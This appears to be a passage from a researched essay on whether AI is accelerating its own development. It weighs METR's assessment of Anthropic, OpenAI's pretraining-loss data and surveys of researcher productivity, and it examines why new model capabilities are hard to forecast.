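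Competition between companies would mostly raise spending on staff and chips. This would speed up progress but not make it self-sustaining, because the extra speed comes from outside inputs. The argument that comes closest to giving scarcity a role is that limited compute would shift research towards algorithms that need less of it. That would change what researchers look for, but the argument does not imply that they would find more than they would with plenty of compute.

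In these models, faster progress and accelerating progress are separate effects, though the catastrophic-risk claim treats them as one. Write the pace of improvement as k × A^E, where k is a constant. Suppose that broader data makes each month of research 50% more productive, whatever the level of A. Then k rises by half and every doubling takes a third less time. With E at 0.8, doublings that would have taken 12, 13.8 and 15.8 months take 8, 9.2 and 10.6, so each doubling still takes longer than the one before. For doubling times to shrink, breadth or pressure would have to raise E above 1, for instance by making each gain in capability more useful for research than it would otherwise be.

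Most experiments on breadth and competition compare learners over one training run or a few rounds, so they provide more evidence about k than about E. To measure an effect on E, researchers would have to follow a broad and a narrow copy of a system through many generations and compare their growth rates at each level of capability. If the broad copy grew 1.5 times as fast at every level, breadth would have changed only k, but if that ratio rose with capability, breadth would have changed E.

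## Is AI already speeding up its own development?

AI companies own most of the data that could show whether AI is already speeding up its own development. In 2026 Anthropic let METR examine some of its data. METR's staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October and published their findings in November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

METR's staff concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, and that most of the speed-up probably came from its own use of AI. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes their list of what they saw, which includes test scores for unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency and training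 compute, spending on AI agents, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. Anthropic held back a few items that it considered too sensitive.

### How an index gives a rate of progress

No single benchmark can track progress for long, because models soon get nearly every question right. Anthropic therefore uses the AECI, its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index from the last section. Such an index gives each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty, using the values that best fit all the known scores. In a simplified version, a model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its ability, 73% if its ability is one unit higher and 88% if it is two units higher. Researchers can then compare an old model with a new one even if the two share no tests, as long as models in between took some of the old model's tests and some of the new one's.

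METR calculates a growth rate by fitting a line to the scores over time. If the models gained 9 points a year up to October 2025 and 17 points a year afterwards, for example, the ratio would be 17 / 9, or about 1.9. METR's actual estimate was also 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic made about as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two.

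The interval accounts for models that lie above or below the lines, but not for an uneven scale. Because the size of a point depends on the formula, ten points near the top may not be the same amount of improvement as ten near the bottom. The tests also favour tasks with checkable answers, so progress on messier work may have sped up less. But the scores could also understate the speed-up. Luisa Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports METR's observation that scores on mathematics tests have not sped up much, even though AI now solves problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

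METR's estimate relies partly on models that nobody outside Anthropic has used. It was higher than Anthropic's own published figure of 1.7 because it included these newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Three of them finished training between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

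### A faster pace or a single jump?

Mowshowitz concedes that, judging by the public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. The philosopher Toby Ord makes a related objection to METR's result, and Rodriguez considers it the strongest objection she has seen. Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and larger runs usually bring a one-off gain. After allowing for that gain, Ord reads the scores as showing progress about 1.4 times as fast as before.

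Suppose models gain 9 points every year, but one model gains 5 extra because the company made it unusually large. That year's gain is 14 points, about 1.6 times the usual, and the next year's is 9 again. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, written soon after the jump, Todd considered whether model size explained it. Mythos cost about five times as much as earlier models, which suggested it was about five times larger. On this view, Anthropic had brought some future progress forward and could not sustain the new rate.

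METR's staff were confident that training compute had not started to grow faster. That doesn't fully answer Ord, because a company whose compute grows at the usual pace can still put an unusual share of it into one model. METR also repeated the analysis with different statistical methods and benchmarks, and with some models left out, and nearly every version gave a ratio of about two. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris instead replies that the test scores were never the main reason for METR's conclusion, only the part that Anthropic allowed it to publish.

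Anthropic's speed-up looks smaller when its models are compared with other companies' models, which could mean that Anthropic started behind and was catching up. METR's staff raised this possibility themselves, and also said that Anthropic might have tuned its models less closely to the tests than its rivals had. Tadepalli, whose estimates of automation appeared in the last section, expected to cast doubt on the result when he checked it against public data, but he ended up convinced.

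I would put more weight on the direction of this result than on its size.

 Even on Ord's reading, progress was 40% faster than before.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR's best guess was that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up as of October 2026. On a simple reading, if progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, AI's share of the 0.9 increase is about 0.7, and progress without AI would still have been about 1.2 times as fast. With Ord's figure of 1.4, the same 80% would make AI's contribution only about 0.3.

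Rodriguez describes the evidence that METR could publish. More hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the speed-up, but METR's staff did not think any of these could explain why it lasted. The evidence includes accounts from Anthropic's researchers, one of whom credited promising discoveries to the fact that "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". The timing also fits, because the speed-up began around October 2025, when Claude became good enough to write code by itself for hours.

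The timing of the bend in the line is weak evidence that AI is speeding up its own development. METR's staff thought that other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025, when the bend occurs. If so, AI's share would have grown later.

An earlier speed-up had a different explanation. In April 2026, the research group Epoch AI tested four measures of AI capability and found acceleration in three. The best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Companies had begun to use more reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer in the same few months, so Epoch AI could not tell which change was responsible. The fourth measure, built from a machine-learning benchmark called WeirdML, showed no acceleration.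 A new training method can evidently speed up progress without AI doing the research, and whether a speed-up appears can depend on the measure.

Rising inputs are another possible cause. *The Real World vs the Graphs*, by Ramez Naam, cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, which found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. The analysis does not determine how much of the acceleration came from AI.

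### Assistance and autonomy

Anthropic's staff told METR that AI sped up their research mainly by assisting people, and that its fully autonomous contributions were not yet important, though some signs suggested they soon would be. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarized METR's view that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

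By Anthropic's own figures, Claude did almost none of the company's research work from start to finish in early 2026 and about a quarter by August, with people supervising. That doesn't necessarily mean Claude was responsible for a quarter of the progress. If it handles the routine experiments and people choose the research directions, its share of the tasks could grow quickly while people still make the most important decisions.

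METR's NanoGPT trial gives some idea of what the agents could do alone a few months earlier. Volunteers in a contest had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, and METR gave six AI models an already highly optimised version and up to $10,000 per run. The agents' progress soon levelled off. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the two best models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, made training about 1% and 1.5% faster, respectively. The apparent gains of two older models turned out to be random noise. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the agents' ideas were usable in principle, but that many were not very original.

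### What outsiders cannot check

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything not already public. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR's staff had found most informative, including their analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and disclose that they depended on the removed material.

Readers can therefore check the arithmetic behind the 1.9, at least in outline, but they can't check the 80% or METR's finding that no shortage of algorithms, data or compute seemed likely to stop progress in the next 12 months. METR's staff had little confidence in that finding, because their picture of the bottlenecks changed several times as they received more data. Infobae reports that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret the evidence even when they had all of it.

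McCandlish defended the removals, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, but the removals leave the public relying on METR's judgment. METR accepts no payment for this work, though AI companies give it access to their models.

An outside check was useful even in this form. Anthropic's threshold for extra safety measures is AI speeding up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In August, its public risk report put the speed-up at less than a factor of two. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's staff, who also read the private version, as saying that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". They calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private numbers. Anthropic has since said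 in a stock-market filing that it has crossed the threshold, based on its current pace and what it expects from its next models.

### Lines of code

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that its typical engineer added eight times as much code per day to the company's shared codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warned that the figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

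Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, found that the figure would imply researchers are more than twice as productive if each line were as useful and concise as before 2025. This held under every standard economic model Kwa tried. For example, in a simple model where code accounts for 40% of what goes into research, with judgment, reading and everything else making up the rest, eight times as much code multiplies output by 8^0.4, or about 2.3.

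The result depends heavily on the assumption about quality. If AI uses twice as many lines as a person would for the same job, the useful amount of code has grown only fourfold, and output has grown by a factor of 4^0.4, or about 1.7. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion. There is also some reason to doubt the quality of AI-written code. When METR (2025) gave an agent a few real software tasks, its code often passed all the tests but very rarely passed a human review. That agent is now old, and newer ones may do better.

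### What employees believe

Anthropic also polled 130 of its research employees, and the median answer was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would without AI, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. By October, informal polls in the company's Slack chat averaged about 12 times for the newest internal model. METR's staff treated those polls as very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and one person's gain is not the same as the whole company's.

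People can be wrong about whether AI is speeding up their work. In METR's randomised trial in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI, yet believed it had made them faster. METR's February 2026 progress report suggests that later models do speed programmers up, but also that this kind of trial has become less reliable.

A productivity multiplier is also hard to interpret. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives one plain reading of "four times", in which Anthropic would be just as well off if it had no AI but every technical employee worked four times as fast, including in meetings and when thinking. The essay calls a gain this large very unlikely. An employee who answers "four times" may instead be thinking of tasks that suit AI, or of tasks that nobody would have bothered to do without it.

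Staff can become much more productive while the company gains only modestly. If labour is only a third of research effort, as in the last section's example, making staff 12 times as productive multiplies total research effort by about 2.3. Some of that gain predates October 2025, so the effect on the recent speed-up would be smaller.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports what the company's researchers would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. This is a better question because answering it means weighing the agents against other resources. The median answer was 40% of the team's staff or, in a separate question, 30% of its compute. If a team does as well with agents and 60% of its staff as with its full staff and no agents, the agents boost its output by a factor of about 1 / 0.6, or 1.7. That is far below 12, though the choice was hypothetical and the survey was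 at a different company.

### Agents at work in OpenAI and Google

OpenAI has published more than its rivals about how often its agents succeed at real research tasks. From March to October 2026, its estimate of their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate also varied with the kind of work, from 79% on tasks that involved monitoring a training run to 35% on launching one and 25% on writing the software that runs finished models.

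Naam draws a sceptical conclusion from these data and similar figures that Google has published. By his calculation, the agents' success rate falls below 80% once tasks are longer than about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already allows for unclear or impossible requests and faulty tools. On METR's tests, by contrast, Mythos Preview reached four hours at the same success rate in early 2026. Estimates that convert newer models' index scores into task lengths are 33 times the OpenAI figure and 41 times the Google figure. Naam also finds that the task length at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than well-known forecasts had predicted.

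Part of the gap comes from how people time the tasks. METR uses the time a generally skilled programmer would need, and a specialist who knows the code might be up to ten times faster. Adjusting for this still leaves a three- to fourfold gap. Agents' success rate falls below 80% at 16 minutes, yet they complete nearly half of the tasks that take two to four hours. This could happen if many failures come from vague instructions or awkward software, because those problems affect short tasks too, and success would then decline only slowly as tasks get longer.

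Naam's figures are strong evidence against the idea that AI can already do research unattended, and a good reason not to treat a benchmark's time horizon as a description of office work. They are weaker evidence against METR's result, because METR attributes the speed-up mainly to assistance. A researcher who can check an agent's work quickly may gain a lot from one that fails half the time. If each attempt takes ten minutes of the researcher's attention and each success saves three hours, ten attempts with five successes save 15 hours and require less than two hours of supervision.

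### OpenAI's pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI published a measurement of pretraining loss, which does not depend on benchmarks or opinions. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a vast collection of text. If the model gives the correct next token a probability of p, the loss on that token is −ln p. The model's loss is the average over many tokens, and a lower loss means better predictions. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* explains that OpenAI measures this loss on a fixed sample of its own code that it keeps out of training.

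OpenAI reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model. A loss of 0.91 means the model gives the correct token a typical probability of 40%, and a loss of 0.76 means 47%. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then dropped steeply in 2026.

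The steep drop does not mean OpenAI's models began improving that much faster overall. Between 2023 and late 2025, most of OpenAI's progress came from later stages of training and from reasoning models, which this measure does not capture. The slow period is therefore a low baseline, and a company that refocused on pretraining would show a sudden speed-up even if its overall pace had not changed. On the other hand, a given fall in loss represents a larger improvement as models approach the minimum possible loss, which is unknown but above zero because some of the text is unpredictable.

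Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz reports this suspicion without giving Ord's reasons. He doubts it, but notes that OpenAI admits to having little held-out data. He also points out that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, with GPT-4o, and that the published figures may not correct for this. If the old tokenizer cuts a text into 1,000 tokens and the new one cuts it into 950 longer ones, a model that predicts the whole text exactly as well as before will have an average loss of 0.96 instead of 0.91, because the same total is spread over fewer tokens. An uncorrected change would hide some of the earlier progress and make the 2026 speed-up look too large by comparison, but it could not have caused the drop in 2026, which came long after the change.

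OpenAI attributes the drop mainly to long-term investments in research and compute, and less to automation, although AI made "meaningful design contributions" to the most recent models. This differs from METR's 80% figure for Anthropic, but the two claims concern different companies and stages of training, and neither company has published enough for outsiders to compare them.

### Separating the models from the company

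All these measurements describe a company and its models working together. While Claude improved, Anthropic's staff also learned to delegate to it and the company spent more on running it. At OpenAI, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices in October, 62% more than in September. Self-sustaining acceleration would have to continue without such growth in outside inputs, so a faster pace under these conditions does not show that acceleration has become self-sustaining. A ratio between two periods also does not show that the pace is still rising within the second one. METR's staff thought it might be, but a year of data from a handful of models is too little to tell.

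The data provide even less evidence about the effects of broad access and competitive pressure. AI agents inside these companies can work with large codebases and real training runs, and the companies compete hard for customers and investors. But nobody compared the agents with otherwise identical ones that had narrower access, or the companies with otherwise identical ones that had no rivals. Better models, wider access and stronger competition arrived together, and any of them could have contributed to faster development.

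A company could separate some of these effects by giving randomly chosen research teams the same model, staff and compute but different access to tools and internal data for several months. It could then compare how much each team improved the next model. Competition between companies would be much harder to vary, but a company could at least give some teams a rival and a deadline and let others do the same work without either.

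## Why are new capabilities hard to foresee?

A company can measure how fast its models improve and still not know what the next one will be able to do. The claim that growth is unpredictable is about these unknown abilities. Most of the evidence comes from language models that do not modify themselves. Since 2022, researchers have argued over whether some of these models' abilities appear suddenly as the models get larger.

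### Sudden jumps and strict scoring

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and gives dozens of examples. OpenAI's smaller GPT-3 models, for instance, scored close to zero on short arithmetic problems, but those with at least 13 billion weights did far better.

Another example is a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance, and its developers suggested that the network's design or training objective might be at fault. Google's PaLM later passed the test with the same basic design, simply by being larger. So even experts who could examine the failing model misjudged what it lacked.

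*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many apparent jumps in capability come from how tasks are scored. Suppose a task has ten steps, a model gets each one right with probability p, and any mistake fails the task. If mistakes are independent, the model completes the task with probability p^10. Raising p from 0.8 to 0.95 then lifts the success rate from about 11% to 60%. At p = 0.5, the model completes about one task in a thousand, so a test with 100 tasks would probably record a score of zero.

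Schaeffer and colleagues found that the sudden jump in GPT-3's arithmetic became a steady improvement when they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under just two all-or-nothing scores.

This explains why many of the jumps look so sharp, but it doesn't make them easy to foresee. Real tasks are often all-or-nothing too. An attack on a computer network, for example, either gets in or doesn't. To use the smooth curve, a forecaster has to work out the steps in advance and measure them, and even a small error in p can make the forecast badly wrong. Someone who expects p to reach 0.9 when it actually reaches 0.95 will predict a success rate of 35% instead of 60%.

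Wei and colleagues had already noticed that models could assign higher probabilities to the right answers while their scores stayed near chance, but they could not use this to predict when the scores would rise. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) still found jumps in score on two multiple-choice benchmarks, even when they scored models by the probability given to the correct answer.

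### Luck in training

A number called the seed sets a model's random starting weights and the random order of its training data. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 small models of each size that differed only in their seeds. They trained the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on longer ones. At many sizes, the models split into one group that could add the longer numbers and another that mostly could not.

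The share of successful models grew fairly gradually with size. But developers usually train only one model of each size, so they don't see this. Suppose 20% of runs succeed at one size and 60% at the next. A developer who trains one of each has a 48% chance (0.8 × 0.6) of seeing a failure followed by a success, which looks like a sudden jump, and a 32% chance of seeing both fail.

The split remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure of error, so strict scoring does not explain it. They found the same pattern in a pretrained language model with half a billion weights. They replaced the last layer of each of 80 copies with different random weights, then trained the copies further on text that included some multiple-choice questions. Some copies scored close to zero because they never learned the answer format, while the others reached at least the 25% expected from guessing.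 The training loss showed no such split. A model three times as large learned the format every time.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines when an ability appears during training. The study used a simple task, continuing a repeated sequence, with ten runs at each of five model sizes. In the smaller models, the ability appeared at widely varying times or never. At each of the two largest sizes, it appeared in all ten runs, usually sooner.

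They also found a cause in the model's "attention", which selects the earlier tokens it uses to predict the next one. The ability appeared when several parts of the network learned to attend to the right tokens. When Baherwani and colleagues copied those attention patterns into a version saved just before the jump, that version could do much of the task too.

These models are tiny by current standards, and the results suggest that luck matters less as models grow. But luck may still matter for abilities that the largest models can only just learn. A company that can afford only one full-size run can't find out what a different random seed would have produced.

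### Attempts at early warning

Snell and colleagues tried to predict when an ability would appear, using only models that still scored at chance. They fine-tuned these weak models, giving them extra training on examples of the task. Fine-tuned models rose above chance earlier than ordinary ones, and earlier still with more examples. They fitted a curve to this effect and extended it back to almost no examples to estimate when an ordinary model would acquire the ability. In some cases the method worked for models trained with up to four times as much compute. PaLM's success on the word-meaning test came with a larger step in size, which took eight to ten times as much.

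*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models predicted each next token in expert solutions. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still predict many of the right steps. Rankings of 18 models based on combinations of these measures had a correlation of 0.81 with their true ranking on hard benchmarks, compared with 0.36 for rankings based on loss on general web text. Within a training run, the method also predicted accuracy across an 18-fold increase in compute with about half the error of existing methods.

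In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) predicted when an ability would appear in individual training runs and recorded the predictions before the data existed. The work also shows that a warning sign can mislead. In one artificial language, a simple sign gave a false alarm in all ten runs where Howe had blocked the ability from developing, while a sign based on more of the underlying mechanism gave none. So far the method covers only small models and abilities whose precursors researchers already know.

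Ordinary trend lines are less dependable. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) found that performance closely followed a simple trend in only 39% of the cases examined, and that seemingly harmless adjustments to an experiment could change the trend completely.

Some forecasting is therefore possible, which counts against the strongest version of the unpredictability claim. But all of these methods can only predict when a model will learn an ability that someone has already named and can test. They can't identify abilities that nobody has thought of.

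### Known loss, unknown abilities

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (OpenAI, November 2026), by the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives a current example of this limit. Log-perplexity is another name for the pretraining loss described in the last section, and perplexity is e raised to the power of the log-perplexity. A log-perplexity of 0.91 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.5, which means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.5 equally likely tokens.

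OpenAI has tracked this measure for years. The table shows which abilities Pachocki associates with each level.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Abilities |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation (GPT-3.5) |
| About 0.91 | 2.5 | Useful step-by-step reasoning (GPT-4) |
| Below 0.8 | Below 2.2 | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
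| 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Unknown |

OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year before the results arrived. Pachocki writes that it was not at all clear beforehand that these abilities would appear at these levels. He expects more transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. He adds that "we may not be testing for them today".

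A model's average loss can hide the improvements that matter most. Suppose one token in a thousand is the decisive step of an argument, and the model's probability of getting it right rises from 0.1% to 50%. That could make a hopeless proof attempt promising, yet the average loss would fall by only about 0.006. Slightly better guesses about punctuation could produce the same fall.

Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted where capabilities would fall on this scale. That seems true, but it is weaker evidence than it sounds, because outsiders didn't have the scale until OpenAI published it, and Pachocki doesn't mention any written forecasts that failed.

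The levels may also be less fundamental than the table suggests. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss but very different abilities, and the mathematical results may owe a good deal to later stages of training, which the loss doesn't capture. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes earlier work in which loss matched capability across changes in model size and design, "as long as the pretraining data is held fixed". Patel's weak correlation of 0.36 came from models with different training data, and OpenAI's data has presumably changed since GPT-3.5.

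Comparing models from other companies could help settle this. Microsoft has reported a log-perplexity of 0.819 for its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's test data, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. If the two models have similar abilities after similar further training, the levels would look more like a general rule.

### What self-modification adds

These methods all extrapolate from earlier versions of a system to later ones. They work best when every version is built the same way, but a self-modifying system can change how later versions are built. Even a change made by people can make a forecast wrong. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes a method that predicts capability from records of models' work on tests that have become too easy. The method did consistently well in coding and cybersecurity but underestimated the mathematical ability of the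 reasoning models of early 2025.

Forecasting errors also compound when each version helps to make the next. Suppose each generation is 50% better than the last on some measure, and a forecaster expects 40%. The forecast for the next generation is 7% too low, but after ten generations the system is about twice as good as predicted.

Chance events early in a run can also determine which capabilities are within reach later. The Darwin Gödel Machine chooses parents partly at random, and its best agent descended from versions that a stricter rule would have discarded. When Lenski and colleagues started 50 identical populations of digital organisms, nobody could have predicted which 23 would evolve the hardest function. After watching those runs, though, a forecaster could reasonably give a 51st population about a 46% chance of evolving it.

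Systems that develop differently can still end up behaving similarly. Kumar and colleagues evolved Core War programs from different starting points, and the programs came to behave more alike, even though their code did not. Researchers have to measure whether small differences grow or fade in each system.

### Surprise by definition

Some researchers want self-improving systems to keep surprising us. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis et al., 2024) defines an open-ended system as one whose outputs are both novel and learnable to an observer. The outputs might be programs, designs or successive versions of an agent.

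Let L(t, T) be the observer's expected error in predicting output number T after seeing the first t outputs. The system is novel if, for every t and every later T, there is a still later output T′ with

L(t, T′) > L(t, T).

In other words, if the observer stops learning at any point, there will always be a future output that is harder to predict than any given earlier one. The system is learnable if seeing more of its history always helps, so that for any t < t′ < T,

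L(t′, T) < L(t, T).

For example, an observer who has seen ten versions of an agent might predict version 11 with an error of 2 and version 30 with an error of 8. After seeing 29 versions, the observer might predict version 30 with an error of only 2.

A television showing random static is not open-ended, because once the observer has learned that every pattern is equally likely, the static gets no harder to predict. A television that keeps switching to unrelated channels is not open-ended either, because past channels don't help to predict the next one.

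The definition depends on who is observing and for how long. An aircraft design that is new to an engineering student might be familiar to a more advanced mind. Hughes and colleagues count AdA, an agent that practised in a simulated 3D world, as open-ended for about a month of training, after which new behaviour became rarer.

If a self-improving system is open-ended for its developers, they can't predict its distant outputs well from what they know now. This follows from the definition of open-endedness and isn't evidence that any real system is open-ended. Under the same definition, the developers could still make good short-range forecasts if they keep learning.

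A result can be predictable even when the outputs that lead to it are surprising. A chess player who can't guess AlphaZero's next move can still be confident that AlphaZero will win. A company might likewise be unable to guess how its next model will break into a test network but be fairly sure that it will. But people can't make this kind of prediction about an ability that nobody has thought to ask about.

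### What Rice's theorem rules out

People sometimes cite Rice's theorem, published by Henry Gordon Rice in 1953, to argue that predicting a self-modifying program is mathematically impossible. The theorem concerns properties of what a program computes, as opposed to how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it has the property.

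No checker can tell, for every program, whether it will ever print a certain password. If such a checker existed, we could use it to find out whether any program P eventually stops. We would write a new program that runs P with its output hidden and then prints the password. The new program prints the password if and only if P stops, so checking it would tell us whether P stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program.

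If we define "ever gains a dangerous ability" exactly in terms of a program's outputs, it is a property of this kind, so no general test can decide it for all programs. But the theorem still allows many useful bounds on particular systems.

- A checker can be right about many programs and answer "don't know" for the rest. Engineers can then run only the programs it approves.
- A limit on running time makes many questions answerable. To find out whether a program prints the password within a million steps, with its inputs fixed, one can run it for a million steps.
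- Limits from outside can hold whatever the code does. A program on a computer with no network connection can't send an email over the internet, however often it rewrites itself.

Strictly speaking, the theorem doesn't apply to a real computer with a fixed amount of memory, because it has finitely many states and one could in principle check them all. In practice there are far too many to check, since just 100 bits of memory have about 10^30 states. For real AI systems, the obstacles are the size of the calculation and the difficulty of saying exactly what to look for. Their behaviour also depends on future inputs, such as web pages that nobody has written yet.

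A program together with all the rules by which it rewrites itself is still a program, so self-modification doesn't create a new kind of impossibility. But it makes bounds harder to keep. A proof about the current code may not cover later versions unless it covers every permitted rewrite or something checks each rewrite before it runs. The theorem also doesn't deal with probabilities, so we can't use it to determine whether forecasts will be right 50% or 95% of the time.

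### How forecasters have done

Forecasts of the pace of AI progress have left a clearer record than forecasts of particular abilities. In August 2025, METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* reported a pilot survey on whether AI progress would triple in speed before 2029. Tripling meant that some two-year period would bring as much growth in effective compute as the six years from 2018 to 2024. Effective compute counts better algorithms as extra computing power. The respondents were eight people with experience in AI research or forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with excellent records on general forecasting questions.

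The experts' median answer was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. When asked to suppose that AI had outperformed human researchers on month-long open-ended projects, the two groups nearly agreed, at 20.5% and 18%.

The question is still open. METR's later estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed doesn't settle it, because that estimate covers one company and uses a different measure and starting period. Even a threefold speed-up would not prove the forecasters wrong, since events with a 20% chance happen one time in five. Both groups thought that techniques applied after pretraining were the most likely to speed up sharply, but this already looks doubtful because OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall steeply in 2026.

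The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, has revised its forecasts often, which shows how unstable they are. Its milestones have also changed over time, and have included the "automated coder" and the "superhuman AI researcher". An automated coder is an AI system so useful that a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. With a superhuman AI researcher, a company would rather rely on AI alone for research than on the best human researchers without AI.

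| Date | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | A scenario in which AI automates coding in 2027 |
| December 2025 | Progress somewhat slower than the scenario; project leader Daniel Kokotajlo now says "around 2030" |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Little change; Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 |
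| November 2026 | All the forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down |

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) partly reversed the December delay, which The Independent reported in *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds', expert warns*. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that better models and evidence had made them somewhat more confident. Less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) called the speed-up that METR attributed to AI "very unexpected" in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They calculated that it was five months ahead of the 2027 scenario they had earlier judged too fast.

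It makes sense to revise a forecast when new evidence arrives, and the November forecast may also be wrong. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also thinks many people should have shortened their timelines months earlier, because the companies were already describing their internal pace.

This suggests that part of the surprise came from secrecy. METR's report gave outsiders information that Anthropic's staff already had. Forecasts would probably improve if companies published such data sooner, but disclosure wouldn't help with abilities that the companies themselves don't expect.

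### Capability has no equal units

Forecasting the pace of progress also requires a scale for measuring it, and Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no good one exists. A one-point rise on a benchmark may be a small improvement at one part of the scale and a huge one at another, whereas a rise of one degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature anywhere. Similarly, a student who gets six questions out of ten right is probably better at mathematics than one who gets four, but the scores don't show that she is 50% better.

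More elaborate measures, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, have the same problem. Lewis compares loss to human reaction time, which has real units and is somewhat related to intelligence, but reacting twice as fast doesn't necessarily make a person twice as intelligent.

Time horizons are measured in minutes, but Lewis doubts that each extra minute reflects the same gain in capability. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 719 minutes. If capability were proportional to time horizon, this single update would be a bigger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. He suggests that the time people need for a task rises exponentially with its difficulty. Steady growth in skill would then produce exponential growth in time horizons.

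The scale can affect whether progress seems to speed up at all. METR's time horizons and Epoch's index both showed faster progress from 2024, but these results may not be independent, because around that point both measures moved from older, simpler tests to newer ones that distinguish better between strong models. This change could make steady progress look faster on both. Lewis calls the evidence for this explanation far from conclusive, but the explanation would also fit the lack of acceleration on WeirdML, a single benchmark.

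His argument does not undermine every claim about acceleration. Whether growth sustains itself depends on the gain in research per index point multiplied by the number of points gained from better algorithms. If Epoch redrew its scale so that every point became two, the first number would halve and the second would double, leaving the product unchanged. But uneven points still matter when economists average over a long stretch of the index, as Cunningham and colleagues did over 16 points.

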